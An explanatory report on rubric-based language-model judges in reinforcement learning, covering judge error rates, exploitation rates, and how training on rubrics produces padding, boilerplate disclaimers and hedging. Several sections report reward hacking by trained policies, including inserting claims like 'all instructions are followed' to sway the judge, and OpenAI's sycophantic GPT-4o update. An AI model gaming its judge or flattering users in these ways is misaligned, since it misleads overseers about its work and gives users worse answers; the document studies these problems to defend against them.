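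Telling a lenient judge to answer "false" when in doubt makes it stricter on positive criteria, but the judge will also skip a penalty when it is unsure whether the fault is present. A developer who adds this instruction should check the penalties again.

Ten faulty answers are too few to measure what share of faults a judge catches. If it catches three of ten, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 7% to 65%. To get more faulty answers, the developer can insert one false claim into each of 50 good answers, so the correct verdict for that criterion is already known. These answers should be excluded from the overall agreement figure because they make the fault look more common than it is.

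### People or a panel of models

Human marking is slow, so many developers compare a cheap judge with expensive ones. Mahmoud and colleagues used GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 as their reference panel. Each model agreed with the majority of the other two on 95% to 97% of criteria.

The panel matched human experts less closely. On about 3,200 expert verdicts in medicine and a similar number in science, each panel member had a macro-F1 of 79 to 81 out of 100, a score that gives equal weight to recognising met and unmet criteria. Mahmoud and colleagues consider this similar to the agreement between human graders on comparable rubrics. The open-weight model GPT-OSS-120B scored 80 in both subjects, and GPT-4o-mini scored 76 in medicine and 75 in science.

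Models may agree with each other partly because they make the same mistakes. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) compared three language-model judges with Jev, a classifier that returns a probability for each permitted verdict and writes no text. It examined Jev's 12 most confident verdicts that disagreed with human labels in each of seven datasets with mostly multi-level criteria. The language models gave the same wrong verdict as Jev 96% of the time, while independent errors would have matched about half the time.

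Some of those errors may be reasonable disagreements. Of the 72 from datasets with several human raters, 62 were on verdicts where the raters were split. But the same pattern appeared on some verdicts where the raters were unanimous. A developer who uses a panel should therefore have people mark part of the sample too, including criteria on which the panel is unanimous. Two people should mark each of those answers, because if they disagree, the criterion is probably vague and a better judge won't help.

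### Seven candidate judges

Mahmoud and colleagues compared candidate training judges with the panel's majority verdict on answers that an untrained 7-billion-parameter policy wrote to 1,000 medical and 1,000 science prompts. Every weight in these rubrics was positive, so a false pass always meant that the judge had wrongly marked a criterion "true". The error columns are shares of all verdicts.

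| Judge | Agreement, medicine | Agreement, science | False passes, medicine | False passes, science | False fails, medicine | False fails, science |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 92.6% | 93.0% | 4.4% | 4.1% | 3.0% | 2.9% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 92.1% | 92.1% | 4.8% | 5.5% | 3.2% | 2.4% |
| GPT-5-mini | 91.0% | 90.4% | 7.7% | 8.4% | 1.4% | 1.2% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 90.4% | 90.8% | 5.0% | 5.7% | 4.5% | 3.5% |
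| GPT-5-nano | 89.4% | 84.8% | 7.7% | 13.0% | 2.9% | 2.2% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 82.9% | 75.8% | 10.3% | 19.8% | 6.8% | 4.4% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 61.9% | 67.5% | 37.1% | 31.0% | 1.0% | 1.5% |

These shares understate how lenient the weaker judges are, because a judge can only give a false pass on a criterion that the answer fails. If the answers failed about 70% of the medical criteria, which fits the untrained policy's low scores, Qwen3-30B-A3B wrongly passed about half of those failed criteria, and GPT-4o-mini, which supplied the rewards for Gunjal and colleagues, wrongly passed about 15%.

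Judges with similar agreement can also differ in the kind of error they make. In medicine, GPT-5-mini and GPT-OSS-20B are less than a point apart in agreement, but GPT-5-mini gives about 50% more false passes. GPT-OSS-20B is therefore the safer choice for training, because a policy can learn to produce whatever the judge wrongly passes. False fails also do harm by withholding reward for real improvements, but training doesn't reward a policy for causing them.

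### The exploitation rate

The table describes answers written before training, and a judge's error rate can grow as the policy adapts to it.

Mahmoud and colleagues track this with an exploitation rate. Every 25 training steps, the training judge and the panel mark the policy's answers to the same 300 test prompts. The exploitation rate is the share, by weight, of newly credited criteria that all three panel models reject. A criterion is newly credited if the judge marks it as met now but marked it as unmet at the previous check. If the judge newly credits criteria worth 5, 3 and 2 points, and the whole panel rejects the one worth 3, the rate is 30%.

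With GPT-4o-mini as the training judge, the rate rose from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. By the end, the panel found that most of the policy's newly earned credit was for criteria its answers did not meet. With GPT-OSS-120B as the judge, the rate stayed between 15% and 21% in medicine and between 19% and 28% in science, with no upward trend. Policies with 14 and 32 billion parameters, trained on medical prompts with GPT-4o-mini as the judge, started near 39% and rose by about 25 points, so a larger policy did not make up for a weak judge.

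The rate probably understates the problem, because a credit counts as valid if even one panel model accepts it. But some rejected credits have nothing to do with learning, since the policy's answers vary between checks and an unreliable judge will newly credit some criteria by chance. The rate's rise during training is therefore better evidence of exploitation than its starting level.

HealthBench scores, which came from a different judge (GPT-4.1), support this reading. The medical policy trained with GPT-4o-mini as the judge rose from 21.4% to 29.3% by step 200, then fell to 27.7% by step 450. The one trained with GPT-OSS-120B reached 31.9% at step 350 and ended at 31.6%. Mahmoud and colleagues trained each combination only once, so some of the difference could be due to chance.

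A developer can reduce the work this check requires by showing the panel only the newly credited criteria, since the calculation uses no other verdicts.

### Three recurring errors

To find out why the training judges passed criteria that the panel rejected, Mahmoud and colleagues had GPT-5.4 describe each of 53,447 such cases in a sentence. A smaller model then sorted the descriptions into three groups.

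One criterion in their rubrics requires an answer to state that plasma volume rises more than red cell mass during pregnancy, which dilutes the blood. The table illustrates each error with an invented answer judged against this criterion.

| Error | Share of wrong credits | An answer the judge might wrongly pass | Rule for wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partial credit for a compound criterion | 36.0% | "Plasma volume rises more than red cell mass." | Give each requirement its own criterion |
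| Treating the implied as stated | 34.6% | "Mild anaemia is normal in pregnancy." | Write "states that", and name a hint that does not count |
| Matching the topic rather than the claim | 29.4% | "The body makes much more blood during pregnancy." | Include the exact comparison, value or direction, and name a near miss that does not count |

In most of the compound cases, the criterion had two requirements and the judge accepted an answer that met only one. The judge's instructions already said to return "true" only if the answer met every part of a criterion, so repeating that instruction is unlikely to help much. Splitting the criterion in two removes the need for the instruction. If the connection between two facts matters, it needs its own criterion, such as "states that the dilution happens because plasma rises faster than red cells". Otherwise an answer could list both facts without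 connecting them and earn full credit.

In about half of the errors over implied content, the judge infers a required claim that the answer never makes. In the rest, the answer makes the claim but omits the reason or qualification, as when it recommends a test without explaining why the patient needs it. A rubric author who wants the explanation should therefore put it in a separate criterion.

In most of the remaining errors, the answer is on the right subject but doesn't make the required claim. In the bread rubric, the temperature criterion could include "saying only that bread goes stale in the fridge does not count". Such near misses are easier to find by reading the wrong verdicts from the validation sample than when writing the rubric from scratch.

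GPT-4o-mini wrongly gave credit about seven times as often as GPT-OSS-120B, but the mix of error types hardly changed across judges, across subjects or during training. Clearer wording should therefore help strong judges too, though Mahmoud and colleagues did not test rewritten criteria.

Better rubric wording can't make a judge count accurately. Liu and Wang describe a prompt that requires the letter p to appear at least 15 times. One answer contains 16 p's and the other 13. Their judge, which counts with a short program, preferred the correct answer in all six runs. A judge that received an equivalent rule but could only read the answers preferred the wrong one in all six.

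A policy can also learn to exploit a judge that only reads its answers. Liu and Wang trained a policy on such a judge's preferences, and 56 of its 541 answers to an instruction-following test claimed to have followed the instructions, compared with one answer from the starting model. Its accuracy on the strictest version of the test fell from 72.1% to 63.4%. A validation sample should therefore include answers that break a rule but claim to have followed it.

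### Checking that the judge uses the criterion

A judge may match an answer to a criterion's topic and pay little attention to what the criterion requires. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) reports a test on 1,000 HealthBench conversations. A small model rewrote each criterion to reverse its meaning, but the answers stayed the same. The judge reversed its verdict on only 16.8% of Gemma's answers and 32.2% of LLaMA's.

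These figures may exaggerate the problem, because two opposite criteria can both be false. An answer that never mentions doctors fails both "advises the user to see a doctor" and "advises the user not to see a doctor", so the judge is right to give the same verdict twice. Strict negations would avoid this, as in the earlier check where each fault is worded both ways. But answers that don't address the topic seem unlikely to be the only reason verdicts stayed the same more than 80% of the time.

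### One call for the whole rubric or one for each criterion

A judge can mark all the criteria in one call or each in a separate call. Separate calls prevent a halo effect, in which a good impression on one criterion raises the marks on others. The cost rises much less than the number of calls. In Rao and Callison-Burch's tests, separate calls cost about 1.8 times as much as a single call for the OpenAI and Google judges.

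Marking all the criteria in a single call seems to differ little in accuracy, on average, from marking them one at a time. Mahmoud and colleagues used a single call, and when they marked their medical validation set one criterion at a time, agreement with the experts changed by less than 1.5 points. Rao and Callison-Burch ran three judges both ways on nine datasets and reached the same overall conclusions about how well classifiers can replace the judges.

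When a judge scores several criteria in a single call, the scores depend on the order of the criteria. In *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* (Xu, Hirasawa and colleagues, 2026), six open-weight judges scored stories on six criteria and summaries on four, with the criteria listed in different orders. Order had a statistically significant effect in 58 of the 60 combinations of judge and criterion. The gap between a criterion's scores in its best and worst positions averaged 0.21 to 0.53 points on a five-point scale, depending on the judge and dataset, and the largest gap was 0.80. These judges had to give scores without explanations, so judges that explain each verdict may be less sensitive to order.

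The order in which a criterion lists its possible scores also affects the judge's choice. Some judges favoured the first option and others the last, and telling them to ignore the order barely changed this. A true-or-false format may not avoid the problem, since the bias was at least as strong with two options as with three for all six judges. However, Xu and colleagues made the two-option version by dropping levels from a five-level scale, which probably left middling answers without a suitable option.

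Averaging the judge's scores over several shuffled orders of the score options improves its agreement with people. Three different orders gave 70% of the improvement that ten orders gave, while repeating one fixed order ten times gave only 8%. Balancing the orders exactly was no better than choosing them at random.

For GRPO training, it may be better to use the same order for every answer in a group. A shift that affects all the answers equally then cancels, whereas different orders would add random differences between them. The order can still change between prompts. This follows from how GRPO works, but Xu and colleagues did not test it in training.

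### When repeating a verdict helps

A judge can also give the same answer a different verdict on a second attempt. How often this happens depends on temperature, which controls how random a model's choice of words is. *Reliability without Validity* (2026) reports, from earlier studies, that more than 95% of verdicts stay the same at temperature 0, but as few as 70% do at temperature 1. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) found that judges choosing the better of two fixed answers changed their verdict 13.6% of the time on average, and more than 20% of the time on 28% of the questions. Rao and Callison-Burch ran GPT-5.6 Luna twice on 82 verdicts at temperature 1, the only setting its provider allows, and 71 stayed the same.

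Averaging several attempts reduces random error in the judge's scores. When Liu and Wang averaged five scores for each answer, the judge scored the answer people preferred higher in 73.8% of pairs, up from 69.1%. Part of that gain may come from breaking ties, which they counted as errors.

Marking an answer repeatedly doesn't correct a consistent bias. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026), an audit of 12 essay-scoring judges, found that nine were reliable after a single marking and the other three after two, but each judge's scores were wrong in its own direction. In a set of learners' essays that Rao and Callison-Burch tested, 36.3% of human raters' marks were in the top two levels, compared with at most 4.2% for Jev and each of the three language-model judges. If a judge marks every answer too low by the same amount, the error cancels out in GRPO but lowers a benchmark score.

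### Choosing a training judge

Price matters in training because it requires many verdicts. In the study by Rao and Callison-Burch, Jev marked all 5,003 answer–criterion pairs for about six cents, while the three language models cost 29 to 325 times as much with separate calls. Jev was significantly less accurate than a language model in only four of 27 comparisons. On HealthBench criteria, it matched the human verdict 77.1% of the time, compared with 70.4% to 79.6% for the language models.

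A developer might let Jev decide the easy cases and send the uncertain ones to a language model. Rao and Callison-Burch found that this can save money, but with inexpensive language models the combination never beat the best single judge by more than 2.7 points, because the language models repeated Jev's confident errors. They did not train a policy on these verdicts. In training, a confident false pass is especially harmful, because Jev would keep that verdict instead of sending the case to the language model.

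A judge that marks rubric criteria well may be poor at other tasks the reward requires. Ryu, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Eat Your Precision*, wanted a judge that could also decide whether each sentence of an answer was necessary and factually correct. They compared five candidates with the majority verdict of GPT-6 Astra, Gemini 3.8 Flash and Claude Opus 5 on 40 medical answers. The table gives correlations with that verdict (1 is perfect) for three of the five tasks they tested.

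| Candidate judge | Meets the rubric criterion | Sentence is necessary | Sentence is factually correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B | 0.59 | 0.35 | 0.35 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 0.61 | 0.56 | 0.68 |
| GPT-4.1 Mini | 0.64 | 0.45 | 0.58 |
| Qwen3.5-122B-A10B | 0.74 | 0.58 | 0.54 |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 0.72 | 0.53 | 0.70 |

Every candidate judge did worse at judging necessity than at marking rubric criteria. Penalties on padding depend on judging necessity, so they may be less reliable. No candidate was best at all five tasks, and Ryu and colleagues chose Qwen3.6-35B-A3B for its average across them. With only 40 answers, small differences between candidates mean little.

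Ryu and colleagues then replaced the direct question about necessity with an easier one, asking the judge which rubric criteria each sentence helps to meet. A sentence earns less credit when others help to meet the same criterion, and sentences with too little credit count as unnecessary. To compare the two methods, they removed sentences from the 40 answers, starting with those marked unnecessary. With the credit method, rubric coverage hardly fell until 40% of the sentences were gone. With the direct question, coverage declined steadily from the start, so some of the sentences the judge called unnecessary were meeting criteria.

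## How training on a rubric produces behaviour nobody asked for

Even an accurate judge scores only what the rubric lists, so if the rubric leaves out a fault such as padding, training can make answers worse in that respect while their scores rise. Mahmoud and colleagues looked for this in a training run where judge errors were only a minor problem.

### A reversal under a strong judge

The researchers compared answers to 500 prompts from the medical policy they had trained with GPT-OSS-120B as the judge with the untrained model's. Their panel of three stronger models judged each pair of answers in two ways. Rubric-based judging used the prompt's rubric. In rubric-free judging, the panel saw only the question and the two answers, rated each answer from 1 to 7 on five qualities, and then gave an overall rating. The rubric-free judges rated every pair in both orders, and the researchers averaged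 the results.

The trained policy won on 85.8% of prompts when judged with the rubric, but the untrained model won on 78.4% when judged without it. Of the 432 prompts where neither method gave a tie, the trained policy won with the rubric and lost without it on 304.

| Rubric-free rating (1 to 7) | Untrained | Trained | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 | +1.07 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 | −0.85 |
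| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 | −2.91 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 | −1.10 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 | −0.15 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 | −1.02 |

All three judges separately gave the trained policy a lower overall rating. The rating fell further when a weaker judge supplied the rewards. With GPT-4o-mini it fell by 2.26 points in medicine and 1.65 in science, compared with 0.95 and 0.31 with GPT-OSS-120B. These ratings appear to come from GPT-5.4 alone. Even in the best case, the science run with GPT-OSS-120B, the trained policy won only 37.6% of the rubric-free comparisons.

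The "rubric-free" judges still had a prompt, which asked them to rate conciseness and relevance and to count false claims. It also said that an answer listing many items with several errors should score lower than a shorter, fully accurate one. This gave the judges explicit reasons to prefer the untrained model's shorter answers, and a different prompt might have produced a smaller reversal. No people compared the answers, so the 78.4% reflects only language models' judgments of good medical advice.

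The factual rating also depends on length. A 5 means one or two incorrect claims and a 3 means three or four, so an answer with twice as many claims and the same error rate can get a lower rating. A patient who reads more false statements is still worse off, but a lower rating doesn't mean that the policy makes more errors per claim.

### Contents are easier to list than faults

Mahmoud and colleagues trace the reversal to what the rubrics check. A rubric's author can list the facts, warnings and features that an answer should contain, but can't list every way the answer might mislead or ramble. Mahmoud and colleagues had a language model sort 12,956 criteria from 500 rubrics by what the judge has to check. Presence-based criteria, which an answer meets by containing something, carried 90.2% of the weight. Absence-based criteria, which it meets by avoiding something, carried 8.6%, and 1.1%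 fitted neither group.

| What the criterion checks | Group | Share of weight | Met by untrained model | Met by trained policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mentions a topic | Presence | 3.3% | 35.0% | 58.4% |
| Lists particular items | Presence | 17.9% | 28.0% | 46.1% |
| States a specific claim | Presence | 49.4% | 21.1% | 33.7% |
| Includes a safety disclaimer | Presence | 8.4% | 25.6% | 60.4% |
| Style and communication | Presence | 11.3% | 54.2% | 59.9% |
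| Contains no incorrect statement | Absence | 3.6% | 36.2% | 39.1% |
| Avoids some other stated fault | Absence | 5.0% | 59.4% | 53.0% |

The share of presence-based criteria met rose from 27.6% to 42.5%, while the share of absence-based criteria met fell slightly, from 51.6% to 49.6%. The policy had almost no incentive to avoid faults because the absence-based criteria carried so little weight. The presence-based gains added about 13 points out of 100 to the average score, whereas the trained policy would have lost only about 4 points by failing every absence-based criterion.

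The exact shares depend on how the classifier sorted the criteria. For example, it counted "Uses clear, jargon-free language" as presence-based, though an answer meets it partly by avoiding jargon. Reclassifying the whole style category would still leave nearly 80% of the weight on presence-based criteria.

The evidence that this imbalance caused the reversal is correlational. Mahmoud and colleagues followed the same prompts through eight saved versions of the policy. Answers that met more presence-based criteria tended to be longer (a correlation of 0.53) and to contain more incorrect claims (0.20), although the share of claims that were wrong did not change. Meeting absence-based criteria had no such link with length. But length and rubric scores both rose during training, so they would correlate even if neither affected the other. A direct test would train a second policy on the same prompts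 with more weight on absence-based criteria, which Mahmoud and colleagues name as a next step. They also trained each policy only once.

On HealthBench prompts, the trained policy's overall rating fell by only 0.24, and rubric-free judges preferred the untrained model on about 57% of the prompts, excluding ties. Mahmoud and colleagues point out that HealthBench's own rubrics are better balanced, with 22.5% of the weight on absence. That balance can't explain the smaller drop in ratings, because the policy had trained on the earlier rubrics and the judges saw no rubric. The prompts probably matter more. The policy's answers became 1.7 times as long on HealthBench and 2.8 times as long on the original medical prompts.

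### A second reversal, and where it doesn't happen

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* reports a similar reversal with a different policy and judge. Training raised its 4-billion-parameter policy's rubric coverage on HealthBench from 26.6 to 32.1. But the policy's score fell from 54.1 to 26.0 on HealthBench criteria that physicians agreed on and that training never used. These criteria test whether an answer gets the main decision right for the user. For the message "My baby has a fever", the policy wrote about 10,900 characters and failed both physician criteria, one of which requires that the referral not be buried in verbose text.

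Two judges that saw no rubric also preferred the untrained model's medical answers. DeepSeek-V4-Pro preferred them in about 66% of pairs, with wide variation between training runs, and GPT-5.6 Luna in about 94%. But on writing, both judges preferred the trained model in nearly every pair, and on dialogue both leaned towards it, GPT-5.6 Luna only slightly. On science they disagreed, with one preferring the untrained model in 1% of pairs and the other in 90%.

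The two studies are not fully independent, because both took their medical rubrics from RubricHub, a collection generated by language models. A weakness in that collection could have caused both results. The studies also give different causes. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* attributes the problem to adding criteria up, which lets easy points make up for a missed decision, rather than to the shortage of absence-based criteria.

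Training on a rubric can also improve answers when they are judged without one. *Chasing the Tail* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) trained a policy on health questions with rubrics that GPT-4.1 wrote. In comparisons with a stronger model's answers, judged by GPT-4.1 without a rubric, the policy's win rate rose from 10.8% to 21.7%. The policy started as a base model, which had little practice at answering questions, while Mahmoud and colleagues started from a model that already followed instructions well. A weak starting model has more room to improve before it needs to pad its answers to gain points.

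### Habits that positive criteria reward

**Padding** has the best evidence. In the run by Mahmoud and colleagues, the average answer grew from 2,086 to 5,778 characters.

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* measured the incentive to add content before any training. It edited the untrained model's answers to 300 clinical cases and recorded how the rubric score changed. Naming a concrete item without discussing it raised the score by 7.3 points. Naming only the topic lowered it by 0.4, and deleting the most important recommendation lowered it by 0.9. A paraphrase with the same meaning moved the score by about 1 point, so only the 7.3-point change is distinguishable from noise. A policy that drops its main advice and mentions one more drug or test therefore scores higher.

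Padding may be a symptom of this incentive rather than the main harm. Cutting the trained policy's answers by 42% in the same study hardly changed its score on the physician criteria, presumably because the shorter answers still lacked a clear decision.

**Boilerplate disclaimers** increased more than anything else that Mahmoud and colleagues tracked. The trained policy met 60.4% of the criteria for including a safety disclaimer, up from 25.6%. These criteria are easy to meet because one sentence, such as advice to consult a healthcare provider, satisfies many of them whatever the question. The rubric-free judges rated the answers slightly lower on safety, by 0.15. Some of the new disclaimers were surely appropriate, but nobody counted how many were out of place.

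A rubric author can make a disclaimer criterion harder to meet with a stock sentence by tying it to the case. A policy can meet "advises seeing a doctor" with the same sentence in almost any answer. To meet "advises seeing a doctor the same day if the fever passes 38 °C in a baby under three months", it has to identify when the advice applies.

The evidence that rubric training causes **heavy formatting** is weaker. Mahmoud and colleagues argue that a policy can satisfy style criteria with verbose, heavily formatted answers, but they did not count headings or bullets, and scores on the style criteria rose only 5.7 points. A judge that scores markdown higher could produce the same habit without any style criteria. To tell these causes apart, a developer could strip the formatting before judging and see whether the policy still adds it.

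**Self-evaluation written to sway the judge** comes from a weakness in the judge rather than from any one criterion. In *AdvancedIF*, He, Li and colleagues (2025) trained Meta's Llama 4 Maverick to follow complicated instructions. Early in their experiments, the policy began adding remarks such as "all instructions are followed" to its answers, and the judge accepted them as evidence. Liu and Wang's policy also began adding such remarks.

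He et al. added two criteria to every rubric. One asked whether the answer was clean, without "weird artifacts such as very verbose self-evaluation", and the other whether it was complete, with no sentence cut off at the end. They report that these criteria solved the problem, and that the self-evaluating remarks and overlong answers returned when the criteria were removed. Their evidence is a qualitative comparison with an example, without counts.

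The scoring rule that He and colleagues used probably helped. An answer earned a reward of 1 if it met every criterion and 0 otherwise, so a single boast reduced the reward to 0. In a rubric that adds up points, a criterion against boasting would lower the score only by its own weight, and a boast that misled the judge on three other criteria could still raise the total. They also trained their judge on human verdicts, which raised its agreement with people from an F1 score of 0.515 to 0.728, where 1 is perfect. They found this judge harder to fool than the original one, so the extra criteria do not explain all of the improvement.

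### What penalties push a policy towards

Mahmoud and colleagues used only positive weights in their training rubrics, so their reversal is not direct evidence about penalties. Very few studies have trained a policy on a rubric with real penalties and then looked for new faults. Most of what follows is therefore reasoned from how scores work, with a few measurements from related settings.

A policy penalised for one form of bad behaviour can keep the behaviour in a form that the penalty doesn't cover. In *ImpossibleRubrics*, Qin, Xie and colleagues (2026) report finding such a gap while building a test of rubrics. Each of their tasks calls for a definite answer that the supplied evidence can't support, and a written certificate lists which claims are dishonest. The certificate for a question on vitamin D and mortality prohibited overclaiming in only one direction. A confident "No, it does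 not reduce mortality" therefore passed, although the evidence was insufficient either way and included a significant result in the other direction. When they rewrote the certificate to cover both directions, the answer failed.

This was one case and involved no training, but it suggests wording a penalty to cover the general fault ("states a definite conclusion in either direction") rather than one instance of it ("claims that vitamin D reduces mortality"). The broader wording needs a better judge, because the judge has to decide what counts as a definite conclusion. An author who widens a penalty should therefore check the judge's verdicts again.

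A rubric can reward hedging. Suppose a policy assigns a 60% probability to bread going stale because its starch recrystallises, and 40% to the bread drying out. If it commits to starch, the bread rubric gives it 5 points when it is right and deducts 4 when it is wrong, for an average of 1.4. If it writes that the cause "may be starch recrystallisation or loss of moisture", a lenient judge will mark the starch criterion as met and find no false claim, because the answer asserts neither cause. The hedged answer therefore gets 5 points every time, and a larger penalty for false claims widens the gap.

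The remedy is to reword the positive criterion, for example as "gives starch recrystallisation as the main cause; listing it among several possibilities does not count". The hedge then scores 0, the same as an answer that names no cause, so the size of the penalty for a false claim determines how likely the policy's answer must be to be correct before committing to it scores higher on average than hedging.

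Penalising hedging has the opposite side effect of rewarding unsupported certainty. In another task, Qin and colleagues asked for one definitive probability that the drug ivermectin prevents certain outcomes of COVID-19, but the evidence they supplied contained no such figure. The rubric, written by a language model, gave 15 points for a single percentage, 15 for using no hedging language and 20 for the value 0.0%, which was based on the mistaken assumption that a lack of trials means zero probability. An answer that asserted 0.0% scored 100, while the honest answer, which explained that the evidence gives no figure, scored 36.

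Qin and colleagues had a strong model write answers to exploit rubrics from 11 generators. On 150 tasks, a dishonest answer scored at least as high as the honest one under between 8% and 26% of the rubrics. The rate depends heavily on how dishonest answers are identified. For one generator's rubrics on a harder set of 45 tasks, changing only the setup used to identify them moved the rate from 33% to 76%. The attacker could also read the rubric, whereas a policy in training has to discover what earns points. These rates therefore measure how exploitable the rubrics are and don't predict how often training would exploit them.

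Penalties can train a model to say too little, because each extra sentence is another chance to incur one. If a weak policy's attempts earn 3 points and trigger 4 points of penalties on average, they average −1, while a reply of "I'm not sure" scores 0. GRPO would then reinforce the non-answer. Giving credit for avoided faults instead of penalties doesn't help, because GRPO's updates are the same either way. Clipping each score at zero removes this incentive, since no attempt can then score below the non-answer, but it also weakens the penalties.

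The clearest measurement comes from *RLVP* (2026), which studies penalties that a program can verify rather than rubrics. When a penalty was the only training signal, task success fell to zero in every run, because the policy found behaviour that broke no rule and achieved nothing. The paper calls this the inaction trap. It recommends pairing each penalty with credit for doing what the rule requires, and removing that credit made learning slower and less stable. Rubrics nearly always have positive criteria, so a complete collapse is unlikely, but a partial one would look like answers that grow shorter and vaguer while their penalties disappear.

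A policy can also avoid a rule by leaving out only the part of its output that the rule applies to. *RUBAS* (2026) uses safety rubrics to train agents, models that carry out tasks with software tools. It deducts 0.6 when the agent's final response contains no reasoning, because an agent could otherwise satisfy the safety criteria by omitting it. Runs that never finish get a fixed −0.5. The paper presents the deduction as a precaution and doesn't report how often agents omitted their reasoning.

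Before training, a developer can check whether a rubric would push the policy towards non-answers. They can score an empty reply, a refusal and a vague one-sentence answer with the full rubric, then compare each score with the untrained policy's average on the same prompt. If a non-answer scores higher, the penalties are too large or the positive criteria are too hard for that policy.

### Two habits in released models

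Developers rarely publish the reward behind a habit in a released model, but OpenAI has done so twice. It did not say whether either reward was a rubric, but in both cases the reward favoured something its designers did not intend.

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) explains why its models kept using goblins, gremlins and similar creatures in metaphors. After the launch of GPT-5.1, the word "goblin" became 175% more common in ChatGPT's replies. A setting called "Nerdy", which gave the model a playful personality, accounted for 2.5% of all replies but 66.7% of the uses of "goblin". In 76.2% of the datasets OpenAI audited, the reward used to train this personality scored answers containing "goblin" or "gremlin" higher than other answers to the same problem.

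The habit of mentioning creatures spread beyond the Nerdy setting, where it had been rewarded. During training, mentions rose by nearly the same proportion in samples without the Nerdy instructions as in samples with them. OpenAI suggests that the habit then grew because later models trained on text that earlier ones had written. GPT-5.5 launched without the Nerdy setting and still mentioned the creatures more than GPT-5.4 did. OpenAI removed the reward and filtered the training data, but GPT-5.5 was already in training, so OpenAI also instructed it to avoid the creatures in coding work.

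A formatting penalty meant only for short questions could spread in the same way. The goblin case also shows how hard it is to define a fault. When OpenAI searched further, it found raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons used as goblins had been, while most mentions of frogs were legitimate. A penalty for the word "goblin" would have missed the other creatures, and a penalty for all creatures would have applied to legitimate mentions of frogs.

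OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes an April 2025 update to GPT-4o that made the model flatter users and endorse their doubts, anger and impulses. The update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that the new reward, combined with other changes, weakened its main reward, which had been limiting the flattery. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days after the rollout.

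Adding positive criteria to a rubric can weaken a penalty, because a fixed deduction becomes a smaller share of the total possible score. An author who adds criteria should therefore recheck penalties that worked before.

OpenAI's tests did not catch the problem. Its offline evaluations generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it. Some expert testers had said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no test for sycophancy that could block a release, and it launched the update based on the other results.

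Both accounts are OpenAI's own reconstructions. OpenAI did not report retraining either model without the suspect reward, which would have been the most direct test. The goblin explanation is better supported because the audit compared the reward's scores for answers with and without the words.

### Over-optimisation

The general name for these problems is reward over-optimisation. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) summarises earlier work on learned reward models, in which true quality first rises with training and then declines while the reward keeps rising.

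Zhang and colleagues explain the decline with a simple mathematical account of training. Training raises the policy's reward r but penalizes it, in proportion to a constant β, for moving away from the starting model. The optimal policy multiplies the starting model's probability of each answer by e^(r/β) and rescales. With 1/β = 10, the multiplier for an answer with a reward of 1.0 is about 150 times the multiplier for one with a reward of 0.5. The trained policy therefore writes mostly the answers that the reward ranks highest, so errors in ranking those answers do far more damage than errors in ranking poor ones.

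They make this exact under two assumptions. The quality of the untrained model's answers is spread evenly between 0 and 1, so an answer's quality is also the share of untrained answers that it beats. The reward may put the answers in the wrong order, but it uses the same spread of values. Average quality after training is then

∫ q(u) e^(u/β) du / (β (e^(1/β) − 1)),

where the integral runs from 0 to 1 and q(u) is the true quality of an answer whose reward is u. The next table gives the result for a correct reward and for two that rank half of the answers backwards.

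| Strength of training (1/β) | Correct reward | Better half ranked backwards | Worse half ranked backwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (untrained) | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 0.66 | 0.60 | 0.63 |
| 5 | 0.81 | 0.63 | 0.79 |
| 10 | 0.90 | 0.60 | 0.90 |
| 50 | 0.98 | 0.52 | 0.98 |

When the rubric ranks the better half of answers backwards, quality rises to 0.63 and then falls almost to where it started, because the policy settles on answers that are only average. When it ranks the worse half backwards, the mistakes stop mattering once the policy no longer writes bad answers. Training less hard, with a larger β, avoids the decline but also gives up most of the gain. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* found something similar in practice. A larger penalty for moving away from the untrained model restored the score on the physician criteria only once the policy had stopped learning.

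Zhang and colleagues argue that rubrics are weak in the region that matters, because an excellent answer and a very good one may both meet every criterion and tie. Their theorem doesn't cover ties, though, since it assumes that the reward has the same even spread as true quality. In the same model, if the reward tied the better half of the answers, quality would level off at 0.75 and never fall. Ties alone therefore explain why answers stop improving, but not why they get worse.

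When all the answers in a GRPO group deserve the same score, any differences in their rewards come from the judge's mistakes. If the judge is slightly more likely to credit long answers or confident claims of success, training keeps pushing the policy toward them, and its answers can get worse.

To reduce ties, Zhang and colleagues show GPT-4.1 two strong answers and the current rubric and ask it to add or refine criteria that separate them. On health questions, a policy trained with the original rubrics beat a stronger model's answers 21.7% of the time. A policy trained with rubrics refined through four such comparisons among varied strong answers won 34.4% of the time, and the HealthBench score rose from 0.300 to 0.351. One comparison between two weaker answers barely changed the results (22.4% and 0.291), which fits the theory. Zhang and colleagues deliberately used GPT-4.1 both to write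 the criteria and to choose the winners, to keep the two consistent, so the win rates can't reveal faults that GPT-4.1 overlooks.

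## Scoring rules that stop easy points from covering a failure

An answer about stale bread can earn 5 of the 10 points without explaining why bread goes stale, by stating that staling is fastest in the fridge and recommending a bread bin. An answer that only names starch recrystallisation also earns 5. When a rubric adds up its points, credit for minor criteria can make up for missing the most important one. This is called compensation, and long rubrics allow more of it. In a list of 30 medical criteria, the decision to send a patient to hospital may be a single item.

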